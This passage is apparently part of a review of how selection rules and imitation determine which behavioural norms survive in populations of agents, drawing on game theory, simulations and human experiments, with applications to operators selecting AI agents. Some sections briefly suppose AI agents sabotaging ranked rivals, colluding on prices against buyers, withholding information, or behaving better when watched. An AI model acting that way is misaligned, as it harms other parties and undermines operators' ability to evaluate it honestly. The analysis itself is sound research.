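The link to the replicator equation takes two steps. If a share $x$ of agents are of type A and the rest are of type B, then a fraction $x(1-x)$ of all observations are of an A by a B, and an equal fraction are of a B by an A. Averaged over luck, the chance that the B switches exceeds the chance that the A switches by $(\pi_A-\pi_B)/(\omega-\alpha)$. The share of A therefore changes in one round by

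$$\frac{x(1-x)(\pi_A-\pi_B)}{\omega-\alpha}=\frac{x(\pi_A-\bar\pi)}{\omega-\alpha},$$

which is the replicator equation in discrete steps. Schlag proves that a large population stays close to this path over any fixed number of rounds, and extends the analysis to games between two populations.

The more obvious rule of copying anyone who did better can spread the worse action. Suppose that a safe action always scores 1, while a risky one scores 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, for an average of 4. When agents of the two types meet, the agent using the safe action switches 40 percent of the time and the agent using the risky action switches 60 percent of the time. The safe action therefore takes over, although its average score is a quarter of the risky action's. Under Schlag's rule these switching rates become 36 and 6 percent, because the risky action wins by 9 but loses by only 1.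 The Fermi rule with a very large $\beta$ has the same flaw as copying anyone who did better. With a small $\beta$, agents copy worse performers almost as often as better ones, whereas under Schlag's rule they never copy worse performers. But the difference between the two types' switching rates is still roughly proportional to the gap in their average scores, so a large population again approximately follows the replicator equation, though more slowly.

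### How truncation removes the doves

Suppose an operator runs the Hawk-Dove game with many agents, pairs every agent with every other, and keeps the top-scoring half each generation. The population starts with 40 percent hawks. Hawks average 8.6 and doves 7.1, so all the hawks survive and doves fill the remaining fifth of the places. The next generation is 80 percent hawks. At that share doves score higher, so all of them survive and hawks fall to 60 percent. Because that is below 70 percent, hawks outscore doves again, and there are now enough hawks to fill every place. Doves vanish after three generations, even though the payoffs have not changed and still favour a mixture. The average score falls to 3.5.

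*Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Tiňo, Chong and Yao, 2012) gives the general formula for selection that keeps only the top-scoring fraction of agents. The table shows that formula applied to this game, alongside proportional selection and Boltzmann selection, which gives each agent copies in proportion to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its score.

| Percentage of hawks by generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
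|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional selection | 40 | 45 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| Keep the top nine tenths | 40 | 44 | 49 | 55 | 61 | 68 | 75 |
| Keep the top half | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 40 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 40 | 98 | 46 | 97 | 36 | 99 | 56 |

Truncation overshoots because it ignores how close the scores are. At 69 percent hawks, the two types score almost the same, but a top-half rule still fills every place with hawks. Proportional selection changes the mix less as the scores converge. Milder truncation also overshoots less. If an operator drops only the lowest tenth, the hawk share eventually fluctuates between about 67 and 78 percent, so both types persist.

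New variants bring doves back only temporarily. If one percent of an all-hawk population switches to dove, the doves outscore the hawks and double their share each generation under the top-half rule, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent. Hawks then make up less than 70 percent of the population, so they outscore the doves, and the doves disappear again in one generation.

Overshooting has this effect only when a type scores worse as it becomes more common. If one type scores higher in every mix, or if each type scores higher as it becomes more common, the higher-scoring type keeps its lead as it grows. If all agents of a type also score the same, truncation then produces the same winner as proportional selection, but sooner.

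### Cycles and chaos

Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, tested selection methods on games of this kind, in which proportional selection leads to a stable mixture. They examined truncation, two close variants of truncation, tournament selection, linear ranking (copies according to rank) and Boltzmann selection. Except for Boltzmann selection, none of these methods reached the equilibrium mixture under any settings. Some populations settled at a point that the game's payoffs don't justify, and others cycled or behaved chaotically.

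A small change to the example produces both cycles and chaos. If the prize is worth 5 instead of 7, the equilibrium is 50 percent hawks. Under a top-half rule, whichever type is in the minority then doubles its share every generation. A population that starts at 40 percent hawks goes to 80, 60, 20 and back to 40, then repeats the cycle forever. One that starts at 41 percent goes to 82, 64, 28 and 56, so the one-point difference grows to 16 points in four generations. This sensitivity to the starting point is a defining feature of chaos.

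Boltzmann selection reached the equilibrium only when selection was weak enough. In the original game, each generation multiplies a small deviation from 70 percent by $1-1.05\beta$. The deviation shrinks if $\beta$ is below about 1.9. Above that, the population overshoots by more each time, until it cycles or swings irregularly, as in the last row of the table. The two Boltzmann rows differ only in selection strength, so an operator who strengthens selection to speed up progress could lose a balance between types that weaker selection would have kept.

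The exact sequences are less reliable than the finding that the population fails to settle. Ficici and colleagues' analysis tracks each type's share of an infinitely large population. Tiňo and colleagues prove that, for truncation, tournaments and linear ranking, such calculations need not resemble the path of any real population, even a very large one. The mismatch arises because a population that rounding has placed exactly on the equilibrium stays there, while one a tiny distance away jumps far off in the next generation.

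### Pass marks and luck

*Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation* (Bauch and Morsky, 2016) compares keeping a fixed fraction of agents, as the operator has done so far, with removing every agent below a fixed score. Payoffs in the model vary by chance. If they vary equally in every pairing of types, the fixed threshold gives back the replicator equation. The type with the higher average payoff is then more likely to pass, wherever the operator sets the threshold. If the variances differ, a suitable threshold can make any boundary state (one where at least one type is missing) either stable or unstable.

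Suppose that each agent in the Hawk-Dove game has only one contest per generation. In a population of hawks, half finish with 12 and half with −5, while a newly arrived dove gets 5 for certain. With a pass mark of 4, the dove always survives but only half the hawks do, so doves spread. With a pass mark of 6, half the hawks survive and no doves do. The all-hawk population is now stable, although doves still have the higher average score. A strict pass mark can therefore protect a norm of fighting, because the winners of fights score high enough to pass. Gamblers had the same advantage under a strict cut-off, but here the luck comes from how the agents treat one another.

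When each agent has many contests, luck averages out. Zhang and Morsky (2025) study this case in *Worst-case control via linear programming* and find that populations generally do not settle at a Nash equilibrium. Agents that clear the threshold gain nothing from a higher score, so any mix in which both types pass stays as it is. In the running example, a pass mark of 7 leaves a population with 40 percent hawks unchanged, since hawks average 8.6 and doves 7.1. At 50 percent, with the same pass mark, hawks average 7.75 and pass, while doves average 6.75 and fail. The next generation consists only of hawks, which average 3.5, so all of them fail and the operator has no agents left after two rounds.

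Luck affects a score less when the score covers more interactions. Zhang and Morsky reran the 2016 model, in which every agent plays every other, and found that the effect of chance largely disappeared in populations above roughly 10,000. An agent judged on a few dozen negotiations is much closer to the case where luck matters.

### Why small comparison groups reward harm

If the operator judges agents against one another, an agent can improve its standing by lowering the others' scores. Suppose that $n$ agents all score $s$, and one of them pays $c$ for an act that takes a total of $H$ from its rivals. Its lead over their average is then

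$$(s-c)-\left(s-\frac{H}{n-1}\right)=\frac{H}{n-1}-c.$$

The lead is positive if the average rival loses more than the agent does. With $c=1$ and $H=6$, the lead is 5 in a pair, 2 in a group of three, and 0 in a group of seven. In larger groups, the act puts the agent behind.

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) adapts the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations and finds this effect in general form. A player following such a strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs, which Schaffer calls "spiteful" behavior. The spite is stronger in smaller populations. For AI agents, the size of the comparison group can matter more than the total number of agents. An operator who has a thousand agents but compares them in pairs, after each pair has worked together, recreates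 the conditions of a population of two.

Economists had long assumed that competition favours firms that maximise profit. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer showed that this assumption can be wrong when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it can still outlast its profit-maximising rivals if it hurts them more than itself.

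*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) applies the same logic to a market where firms choose how much to produce. The firms tend to copy whatever has been successful and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce the competitive (Walrasian) quantity, which is the amount they would choose if they took the market price as given. The price then equals the cost of producing one more unit.

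Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 900. If one firm raises its output to 35 units, the price falls to 35, its profit drops to 875, and its rival's drops to 750. Both firms now earn less, but a rival that copies the higher earner will also produce 35 units. The same thing can happen from any shared output below 45 units, because the firm that sells more earns more whenever the price is above cost. At 45 units each, the price is 10, profits are zero, and neither firm can earn more than the other by changing its output.

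The firms lose 1,800 in combined profit compared with the Nash equilibrium, while buyers gain 2,250 from the lower price and higher output. Whether an operator should welcome such a process therefore depends on whom it harms. It may lower prices among competing sales agents, but it rewards withholding information among agents that are supposed to share it.

Vega-Redondo's theorem holds only if the firms are identical. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that if firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount recurs some of the time. The competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well in the paper's experiments with people.

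The outcome also depends on the firms copying the rivals they compete against. In the two-population version of Schlag's model, each agent plays against members of the other population but copies members of its own. Hurting an opponent then gives an agent no advantage over those it is compared with. An operator can create the same separation by comparing a negotiating agent with others that do the same job for different clients, rather than with the agent it negotiates against.

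### Agents that reason about the rule

In most of these models, an agent keeps its behaviour until it is replaced or copies another, and it never works out which behaviour would be best for it. Traulsen and Hauert contrast such copying with "best reply" behaviour, in which individuals choose whatever does best against the current population, even if nobody is doing it yet. An agent that reasons this way could reintroduce a norm that selection had removed.

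How agents reason can also change which norms survive. *The Cooperation Ceiling* compares rules under which players look at one another's payoffs with rules under which each player considers its own possible payoffs. In the games it covers, where defectors outscore cooperators, cooperation has an upper limit under the first kind of rule, and the second kind can exceed it. Suppose three agents can each pay 1 into a pool, which is then multiplied by four and shared equally. If all are paying and one stops, it saves 1 but loses 4/3 from its share, so it is 1/3 worse off. The other two lose 4/3 each, so the agent that stopped now has the highest score, and imitators will copy it. An agent that considers its own possible payoffs will pay, because paying earns it 1/3 more.

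Foresight does not always help outsiders. In market experiments that Friedman, Huck and colleagues describe, players learned that rivals quickly matched any departure from cooperation and any return to it. Their output moved towards the collusive level, which benefits firms and harms buyers. Pricing agents that anticipate one another's responses might do the same, even where simple imitation would lead to competitive prices.

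An agent that knows the selection rule can also adapt its behaviour to it. Under a ranking, it has a reason to sabotage rivals that it doesn't have under a pass mark, and the two rules also differ in what agents gain by agreeing not to sabotage each other. Suppose two agents each score 10, and either can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 3. If the operator keeps only the higher scorer, each agent has an even chance of survival whether both sabotage or neither does, so an agreement gains them nothing. If the operator instead keeps every agent that scores at least 8, both survive if neither sabotages, but both fail with 6 points each if both do.

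## Computer simulations that change only the selection rule

A computer simulation can compare selection rules by holding the game and the payoffs fixed and changing only how agents' scores determine how many copies each gets. A firm is unlikely to repeat a year of business with the same agents and customers just to test another rule. Simulations can also include mutation and chance, which many of the equations leave out.

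### One game under five rules

Lichocki and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 individuals, each of which either always cooperated or always defected. In every generation, each individual played a prisoner's dilemma with a partner. Cooperating lowered an individual's own score by $C$ and raised its partner's by $B$. A cooperator scored $B$ with another cooperator and 0 with a defector, while a defector scored $B+C$ with a cooperator and $C$ with another defector.

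An individual met a partner of its own type with probability $r$, which the paper calls relatedness, and otherwise met a random member of the population. Among AI agents, $r$ would be above zero if copies of the same agent worked together more often than they would by chance.

The paper compares five selection methods: proportional selection, rank selection, tournaments and two kinds of truncation. Rank selection gives copies in proportion to an individual's place in the ranking. In one kind of truncation the survivors leave equal numbers of copies, and in the other they leave copies in proportion to their scores. Lichocki and colleagues used three cut-offs for each kind of truncation and three tournament sizes, which made eleven treatments in total. They fixed $C$ at 1, combined each treatment with 40 values of $B$ and 51 values of $r$, and ran every combination 30 times, for a total of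 more than 670,000 runs. Each run started with defectors only and lasted 1,000 generations, and each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching type.

They also derived the conditions under which each type can invade, meaning spread while still rare. If an operator keeps the top fraction $t$ and copies the survivors equally, cooperation invades when $r>t$ and defection invades when $r<1-t$. In tournaments of size $s$, the conditions are $r>1/s$ and $r<1-1/s$. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the case $B=3$, $C=1$ and $r=0.4$.

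| Rule | Cooperation invades if | Defection invades if | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional selection | r > C/B | r < C/B | Cooperation |
| Rank selection | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 | Defection |
| Keep the top four-fifths | r > 0.8 | r < 0.2 | Whichever came first |
| Keep the top half | r > 0.5 | r < 0.5 | Defection |
| Keep the top fifth | r > 0.2 | r < 0.8 | Lasting mixture |
| Tournaments of two | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 | Defection |
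| Tournaments of five | r > 1/5 | r < 4/5 | Lasting mixture |

The simulation results closely matched these conditions, but they tested only half of the prediction for the top four-fifths because no run started with cooperators.

### Why the size of the benefit stops mattering

Proportional selection depends only on average scores. A rare cooperator meets its own type with probability $r$, so it averages $rB$, while the defectors around it score about $C$. Cooperation therefore spreads if $rB>C$, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. In the example, lowering the benefit from 3 to 2 would raise the threshold for $r$ from one third to one half and turn a cooperative population into one of defectors.

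Under truncation with equal copying, nearly everyone in a population of defectors scores 1. A rare cooperator scores 3 and ranks near the top if it meets its own type, but scores 0 and ranks last if it meets a defector. If the operator keeps the top fraction $t$, a share $r$ of the cooperators survive and each leaves $1/t$ copies on average, so they spread if $r/t>1$. Cooperators that meet their own type would rank just as high if the benefit were 1.1 or 1,000. Redesigning a task so that help is worth more to the agent receiving it could be enough to make helping spread under proportional selection, but it would change nothing under a rule that uses only ranks.

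The same reasoning explains the mixture. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector that meets a cooperator scores 4 and ranks first, so defectors spread if $(1-r)/t>1$. When the operator keeps only a fifth of the agents, survival depends mostly on having met a cooperator, which some agents of both types do. Strict truncation thus lets cooperation start at lower relatedness than the top-half rule does, but makes it harder for cooperation to take over completely.

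These thresholds assume that each score comes from a single meeting. If scores averaged many meetings, the gap between cooperators' and defectors' average scores would be $rB-C$ whatever the mix of the two types, and truncation, tournaments and proportional selection would all favour the same type, cooperators in the example.

The lasting mixture was also less steady than it appears in the table. When the operator kept the top fifth, populations with $r$ between 0.25 and 0.5 were unstable. Lichocki and colleagues attribute this to drift, since few individuals became parents. Overshooting probably contributed too. In a very large population under this rule, a defector share of $q$ becomes $5(1-r)q(1-q)$ in the next generation, provided at least a fifth of the agents met a cooperator. The share settles at a steady value only if $r$ is at least 0.4. Below that, the population overshoots, as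 it did in the Hawk-Dove game.

Lichocki and colleagues also ran simulations that replaced one individual at a time instead of the whole population at once. The level of cooperation hardly changed, so the differences between the rules do not depend on synchronized generations.

### When scores tie

The way a selection rule handles ties can also be enough to determine whether agents cooperate. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt a simulation by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod in which each of 100 agents carries a number called a tag. An agent donates to another it meets if their tags are similar enough, which lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. At the end of each generation, the program compares each agent with a randomly chosen other and copies the higher scorer. In their original description, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod did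 not say what happens when the two scores are equal.

When agents had two chances to donate per generation, they donated 42.6 percent of the time if the program broke ties at random and 4.4 percent if each tie went to the agent whose turn it was. With three chances, the donation rate was 73.7 percent under both rules. But when Edmonds and Hales allowed donations only between agents with identical tags, the rate at three chances was 75.3 percent with random tie-breaking and zero when ties went to the agent whose turn it was.

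The likely reason is that at first no two tags match, so no agent donates and all score zero. If every tied agent keeps its own place, no tag is duplicated and no agent gets a match. Random tie-breaking duplicates some tags by chance, and the agents that share a tag then start donating to each other. Operators also have to choose how to break ties when many agents reach the maximum score on a benchmark. Keeping the incumbents prevents rare types from spreading by chance, even though it may look neutral.

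### Norms that agents enforce by punishment

No agent punishes defectors in these simulations, but the political scientist Robert Axelrod included punishment in his definition of a norm. According to his *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), a norm exists to the extent that individuals usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they don't.

In Axelrod's norms game, 20 players each have two traits, boldness and vengefulness, set at one of eight levels from 0 to 1. Each player gets four chances to defect per generation. Each chance has a randomly drawn probability that any given other player will see the defection, and the player defects if this probability is lower than its boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that a player punishes a defection it sees. A player who defects gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. A player who punishes a defector loses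 2 points, and the defector loses 9.

Axelrod gives the example of a player called Lee, who gained 3 points by defecting once and lost 9 when punished for it. Lee lost another 36 points from other players' defections and 18 from punishing nine of those defections, for a total score of −60. Lee therefore lost twice as many points by enforcing the norm as by being punished for breaking it.

Players who score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program adjusts the total to keep the population at 20, and mutation occasionally changes a trait. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change who survives, because the cut-offs move with the average and the spread.

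Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. One run ended with a partial norm against defection, two with little boldness and little vengefulness, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. Across the runs as a whole, boldness fell first because punishment was common. Vengefulness fell next because punishers lost points and gained nothing. Once few players punished, boldness rose again and the norm collapsed.

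Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Players could now also punish anyone who let a defection pass. As with defectors, the punisher lost 2 points and the punished player lost 9. All five new runs ended with high vengefulness and little defection. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if a population starts out vengeful enough. He assumed that a player was as likely to punish a failure to punish as to punish a defection. He considered this link essential, because without it players could first stop punishing non-punishers and then stop punishing defectors.

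### What longer runs and other rules did to the metanorm

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which Axelrod did not have the computing power to do. In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. In the metanorms game, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed too.

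The norm's success makes it vulnerable. When boldness is very low, almost nobody defects, so players rarely get to punish anyone and their vengefulness has little effect on their scores. Vengefulness can then drift down by chance. Others are unlikely to see the few defections that still occur, so a player that doesn't punish one is unlikely to be caught either. If vengefulness has fallen far enough by the time somebody defects openly, defection raises a player's score and selection pushes the norm towards collapse.

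Galan and Izquierdo then kept the game and changed the selection rule. They tried three alternatives to Axelrod's:

- **Random tournament:** the program draws two players at random and copies the higher scorer, 20 times over.
- **Roulette wheel:** each player's chance of being copied is proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the lowest score.
- **Average selection:** players at or above the average leave two copies and the rest leave none, before the program adjusts the total to 20.

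The rules produced substantially different results, particularly in the early generations. Under random tournaments, the norm collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability that it was in a collapsed state was close to one.

All four rules favour higher scorers, and under each of them the same two states, full enforcement and collapse, resist a single mutant. The rules differ in how much the copying depends on chance. When all 20 players have the same score, a random tournament in effect fills each place with a player drawn at random, so about 36 percent of players leave no copies. Under Axelrod's rule, as Galan and Izquierdo programmed it, each tied player gets two copies and the program then removes half of all copies at random, so only about 24 percent leave none. Average selection is also noisy, because a tiny difference in score can decide whether a player leaves two copies or none.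 More noise lets vengefulness drift further before the next defection tests it.

Changing other parts of the model could also reverse the result. With a tenth of the original mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner, because mutation had produced the occasional defections that kept vengefulness useful. The original payoffs were also extreme, since in one round a player could gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and the penalty of metapunishment by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. When they instead raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. The larger reward made defections more frequent and easier to see, so failing to punish them became riskier.

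These results remove the condition in Axelrod's conclusion. The starting population affects the first generations but makes no difference in the long run, because mutation can turn any population into any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical note on the game, adds that without mutation the starting population would still matter in the long run, since a population in which everyone had the same strategy would never change.

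How much the long run matters depends on how often an operator replaces agents. Galan and Izquierdo point out that a generation in the model has no defined length in real time. If a firm replaced agents weekly, Axelrod's 100 generations would take about two years, and a million generations about 19,000 years. For such a firm, Axelrod's short-run result could be more relevant, provided its selection rule were as weak and had as little noise as his. A firm that used random tournaments could not rely on that result.

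Other replications disagree about whether the two kinds of punishment need to be linked. *The evolution of metanorms* generally supported Axelrod's results, but found that players need not be equally vengeful towards defectors and non-punishers. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, by contrast, found that evolution minimises the willingness to punish non-punishers unless the model ties it to the willingness to punish defectors. Galan and Izquierdo also think the norm is unlikely to last without the link. Whether the link holds for AI agents is an empirical question, since a single line about reporting misconduct in a prompt might produce both behaviours or only one.

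### When agents meet and copy only their neighbours

In many deployments, agents deal with a few regular partners and their operators see only a few rivals. Modellers usually represent this with a lattice, a grid on which each agent plays with its neighbours and copies from them. In 1992 Nowak and May found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could survive on such a grid because cooperators formed clusters and helped one another. Later studies of the Hawk-Dove game reached conflicting results.

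Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, traced much of the conflict to the copying rule. They simulated a wide range of games on grids and random networks under several copying rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, the grid's benefit to cooperation practically disappeared unless each agent copied its best-scoring neighbour, the rule Nowak and May had used. The benefit was more robust in the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by matching the other and both do best if both cooperate. They also rejected an earlier claim that the copying rule hardly matters, because the simulations behind it had stopped after less than a tenth of the time they needed to settle.

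A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why the selection rule matters. Suppose each agent has eight neighbours and scores 1 for each cooperating neighbour if it cooperates, or 1.8 if it defects. Cooperators on the border have five cooperating neighbours and score 5, those behind them score 8, and defectors on the border score 5.4. If each agent copies its highest-scoring neighbour, the border cooperators copy the cooperators behind them and keep cooperating. If instead each agent looks at one random neighbour and sometimes copies it when it has scored more, some border cooperators will copy a defector. Border defectors won't copy a cooperator, because the cooperators next to them score only 5, so defection spreads.

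*Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices* (Morsky and Bauch, 2017) notes that most models of this kind use proportional selection or have agents copy the best performer, and explores truncation instead. On a grid, a fixed cut-off can wipe out the whole population if it is too high. In the border example, a cut-off of 3 removes defectors deep in their own territory, who score 0, and leaves room for copies of their neighbours. With a cut-off of 9, no cooperator can survive, because even eight cooperating neighbours give it only 8 points. A defector surrounded by cooperators scores 14.4 and survives, but once only defectors are left, they all score 0 and are removed.

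Neighbourhoods also affect who can enforce a norm. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) placed 50 players on networks, where each player copied its neighbours through a local form of roulette-wheel selection. They found that, for a given number of neighbours, a lasting norm was more likely if a player's neighbours were connected to one another. A player who let a defection pass could be punished only by a third player connected to both that player and the defector.

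The order of removal and copying can matter too. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) simulates groups on a lattice under two procedures. Cooperation was somewhat lower when a group was removed first and its best-performing neighbour filled the gap than under the reverse order. Under removal first, cooperation was highest when the program chose the group to remove at random. This is like an operator retiring agents at random but choosing their replacements selectively, which is still a form of selection.

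### What fixed strategies leave out

In Lichocki and colleagues' simulations, a strategy is a single bit. An individual that cooperates does so with every partner. It cannot retaliate, read the selection rule or behave better when watched, whereas a language model can do all three. Axelrod's players are only slightly more flexible. Axelrod notes that they do not look ahead, so they never punish a defection to discourage later ones. Language models can also discuss enforcement, and in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) a principle resembling a metanorm arose from the agents' discussions.

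The selection rule might matter less when agents can use richer strategies. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, populations of 100 learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma under six levels of selection strength, from nearly random copying to nearly always copying the best. Average cooperation stayed between 73 and 82 percent, with no steady trend. But each level had only eight runs, and the averages were much less certain at two of the three strongest levels, so strong selection may have made outcomes harder to predict.

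Relatedness is also harder to determine for language models. Lichocki and colleagues fixed $r$ in each run, but in a real population it could change as agents choose their partners. Relatedness measures how much more alike partners are than two random members of the population, so a base model shared by every agent does not raise $r$. An operator could estimate $r$ from records of which agents worked together and how each behaved.

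The simulations differ most from redeployed AI agents in how mutation works. In the simulations, mutation flips a bit without favouring either behaviour, while a language model that rewrites prompts can be biased towards one. The language model also copies less exactly, which could undo cooperation. When Edmonds and Hales added very slight noise to the tags during copying, donations at three chances per generation fell from 73.7 to 4.0 percent, because cooperation in that simulation had depended on agents sharing exactly the same tag.

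## Experiments on people who copy the successful or the majority

People often choose and configure AI agents after seeing what others use, so the way people copy one another is part of many selection regimes. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the spread of habits and ideas through a population, have tested how people copy one another in games played for money. In most of these experiments, participants see some information about others and decide for themselves how to use it, rather than having a program impose a copying rule.

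### Success, the majority and prestige

Much of the theory goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* treated cultural change as a kind of evolution. Theorists in this tradition study payoff-biased imitation, in which people copy those who score higher, as well as conformist and prestige-biased copying.

Conformist copying means adopting the majority's behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose 60 percent of a population shares its data. A newcomer who copies one person at random has a 60 percent chance of sharing, so on average the norm doesn't change. A newcomer who looks at three people and follows the majority of them has about a 65 percent chance of sharing. If only 10 percent of the population shares, that chance falls to about 3 percent. Conformists therefore strengthen whatever is already common,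 good or bad, and a rare behaviour has little chance of spreading among them.

Prestige-biased copying means imitating people whom others respect. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that followers defer to such people in exchange for the chance to learn from them. Prestige is a useful cue when nobody can see who does well. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) also distinguishes direct evidence of success from indirect cues such as age or social rank.

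Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have argued that copying the successful or the majority helped human cooperation evolve. Conformity makes members of a group alike while groups stay different from one another, so competition between groups can favour the cooperative ones. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), a review of this theory, objects that the theory needs people to copy with little concern for their own payoffs. If such copying kept lowering people's payoffs, more sophisticated strategies would probably outcompete it.

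### Groups of people who look at earnings

Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, tested what happens when people who look at others' payoffs play together. In their social dilemma, five players repeatedly chose between cooperating and free riding. Each cooperator gave up 20 points and added 12 to the earnings of every member, including itself. Players averaged 40 points each if all cooperated and nothing if nobody did.

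In a group with three cooperators, each cooperator averages 16 points and each free rider 36. A cooperator that compares earnings sees the 20-point gap and switches to free riding. Its average rises by only 8 points, because its own contribution had been raising everyone's earnings, and everyone else's average falls by 12. The remaining cooperators still see a 20-point gap and switch for the same reason, until nobody cooperates and everyone averages zero.

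The experimenters added random noise to each payoff with a standard deviation of 20 points, as large as the payoff gap between free riders and cooperators. As a result, a given cooperator would out-earn a given free rider in about a quarter of rounds.

The 200 participants, mostly students in Groningen, first played this game and three others for 20 rounds each. Before each choice they could pay a small fee for up to four facts about the other players' previous round. Nearly 87 percent of requests were for either the choices of all four others or the choices and earnings of two of them. Of the 145 people who asked for information in all three games where players affected one another, 69 looked mainly at choices in every game, 23 looked mainly at earnings, and the rest varied. Nobody knew who the others were, so prestige played no part.

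A month later, the researchers sorted 160 of the participants into 16 groups of people who looked at choices, eight groups of people who looked at earnings, and eight mixed groups. In the first round of the dilemma, 36 percent of the choice-watchers and 35 percent of the earnings-watchers cooperated. Over the whole game, the choice-watchers cooperated significantly more than the earnings-watchers and earned more. The mixed groups cooperated at a rate between the two.

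People who had seen earnings were more likely to switch to the opposite choice the more it had earned, much as the theory of payoff-biased imitation assumes. People who had seen only choices departed from textbook conformity. Cooperators were more likely to continue if they saw many other cooperators, but free riders returned to cooperation 35 percent of the time however many cooperators they saw. Their groups settled at an intermediate level of cooperation instead of converging on one choice.

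In the University of Groningen's *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behaviour* (2015), a press release, van den Berg attributes the selfish decisions directly to the information on success. The nearly equal first rounds support this, as does a simulation that reproduced the gap from the observed responses alone. But the researchers grouped people by an existing habit rather than assigning the habit at random. The free riders' steady 35 percent cooperation rate is also hard to attribute to the information, since its content made no difference. Free riders who bought no information cooperated in the next round only 16 percent of the time, but perhaps those who paid to see others' choices were already thinking of going back to cooperation.

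### When experimenters control the information

*Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) varied what players could see in public-goods games, where each player decided how much of 20 units to contribute to a group. Information about other people never increased contributions and usually reduced them. Contributions were lowest when players could see how successful individuals behaved. Players preferred copying those individuals, who contributed less, to copying common behaviour.

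Burton-Chellew and colleagues report that the median contribution fell below 3 units by the final round in every treatment with information, and reached zero in five of the eight social-learning treatments. Each of those eight treatments had only 24 players, and players in the same group influence one another, so the overall decline is more certain than the ranking of the treatments.

The experiment also shows that a study will overestimate conformity if it counts every move towards the average, because some of those moves happen by chance. Among 288 people who received no information between rounds, Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that those who had contributed less than their groupmates tended to contribute more the next time, and those who had contributed more tended to contribute less. These people could not have been conforming, because they never saw what the others gave. Someone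 who has just given nothing can only give nothing again or give more, and unusual choices tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

People can also learn to free ride with nobody to copy. Most public-goods experiments show players both their own payoffs and other people's decisions, which makes it hard to tell what drives the decline in contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information among 616 participants at Swiss universities. They report that payoff information made contributions fall further, while information about others had a small or negligible effect. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 public-goods games. Hiding other people's earnings would therefore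 stop players from copying high earners, but players could still learn to free ride from their own payoffs.

Neither kind of learning inherently favours selfishness. If free riders have to pay fines that exceed what they save, cooperators earn the most, and people who copy success will copy them. Criticism alone may not be enough. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) compared the two in an experiment and found that punishment worked better over the long term. Its explanation is that people respond to disapproval at first but get used to it if it never affects their payoffs.

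### Direct rivals or people in the same position elsewhere

In van den Berg's dilemma, people compared themselves with members of their own group. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, changed whose success people saw. In their experiment, 162 participants in Bonn played 60 rounds of a market game in groups of three, choosing among five actions that represented output levels. Nobody knew how choices determined profits. Each player kept one of three roles throughout, and a computer formed new groups every round with one player in each role.

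After each round, a third of the participants saw the choices and profits of their two rivals. Another third saw those of the two players who had the same role in other groups. The rest saw both sets of information.

The same theory of relative payoff applies when real people decide whether to copy. Suppose all players choose the middle output, which is the Nash equilibrium, and earn 900 each. If one player raises output by a step, that player's profit falls to 864, but the two rivals' profits fall to 720. Rivals who see these figures will think the higher output is better and copy it. Players in the same role in other groups, who compare the 864 with their own 900, will not copy it.

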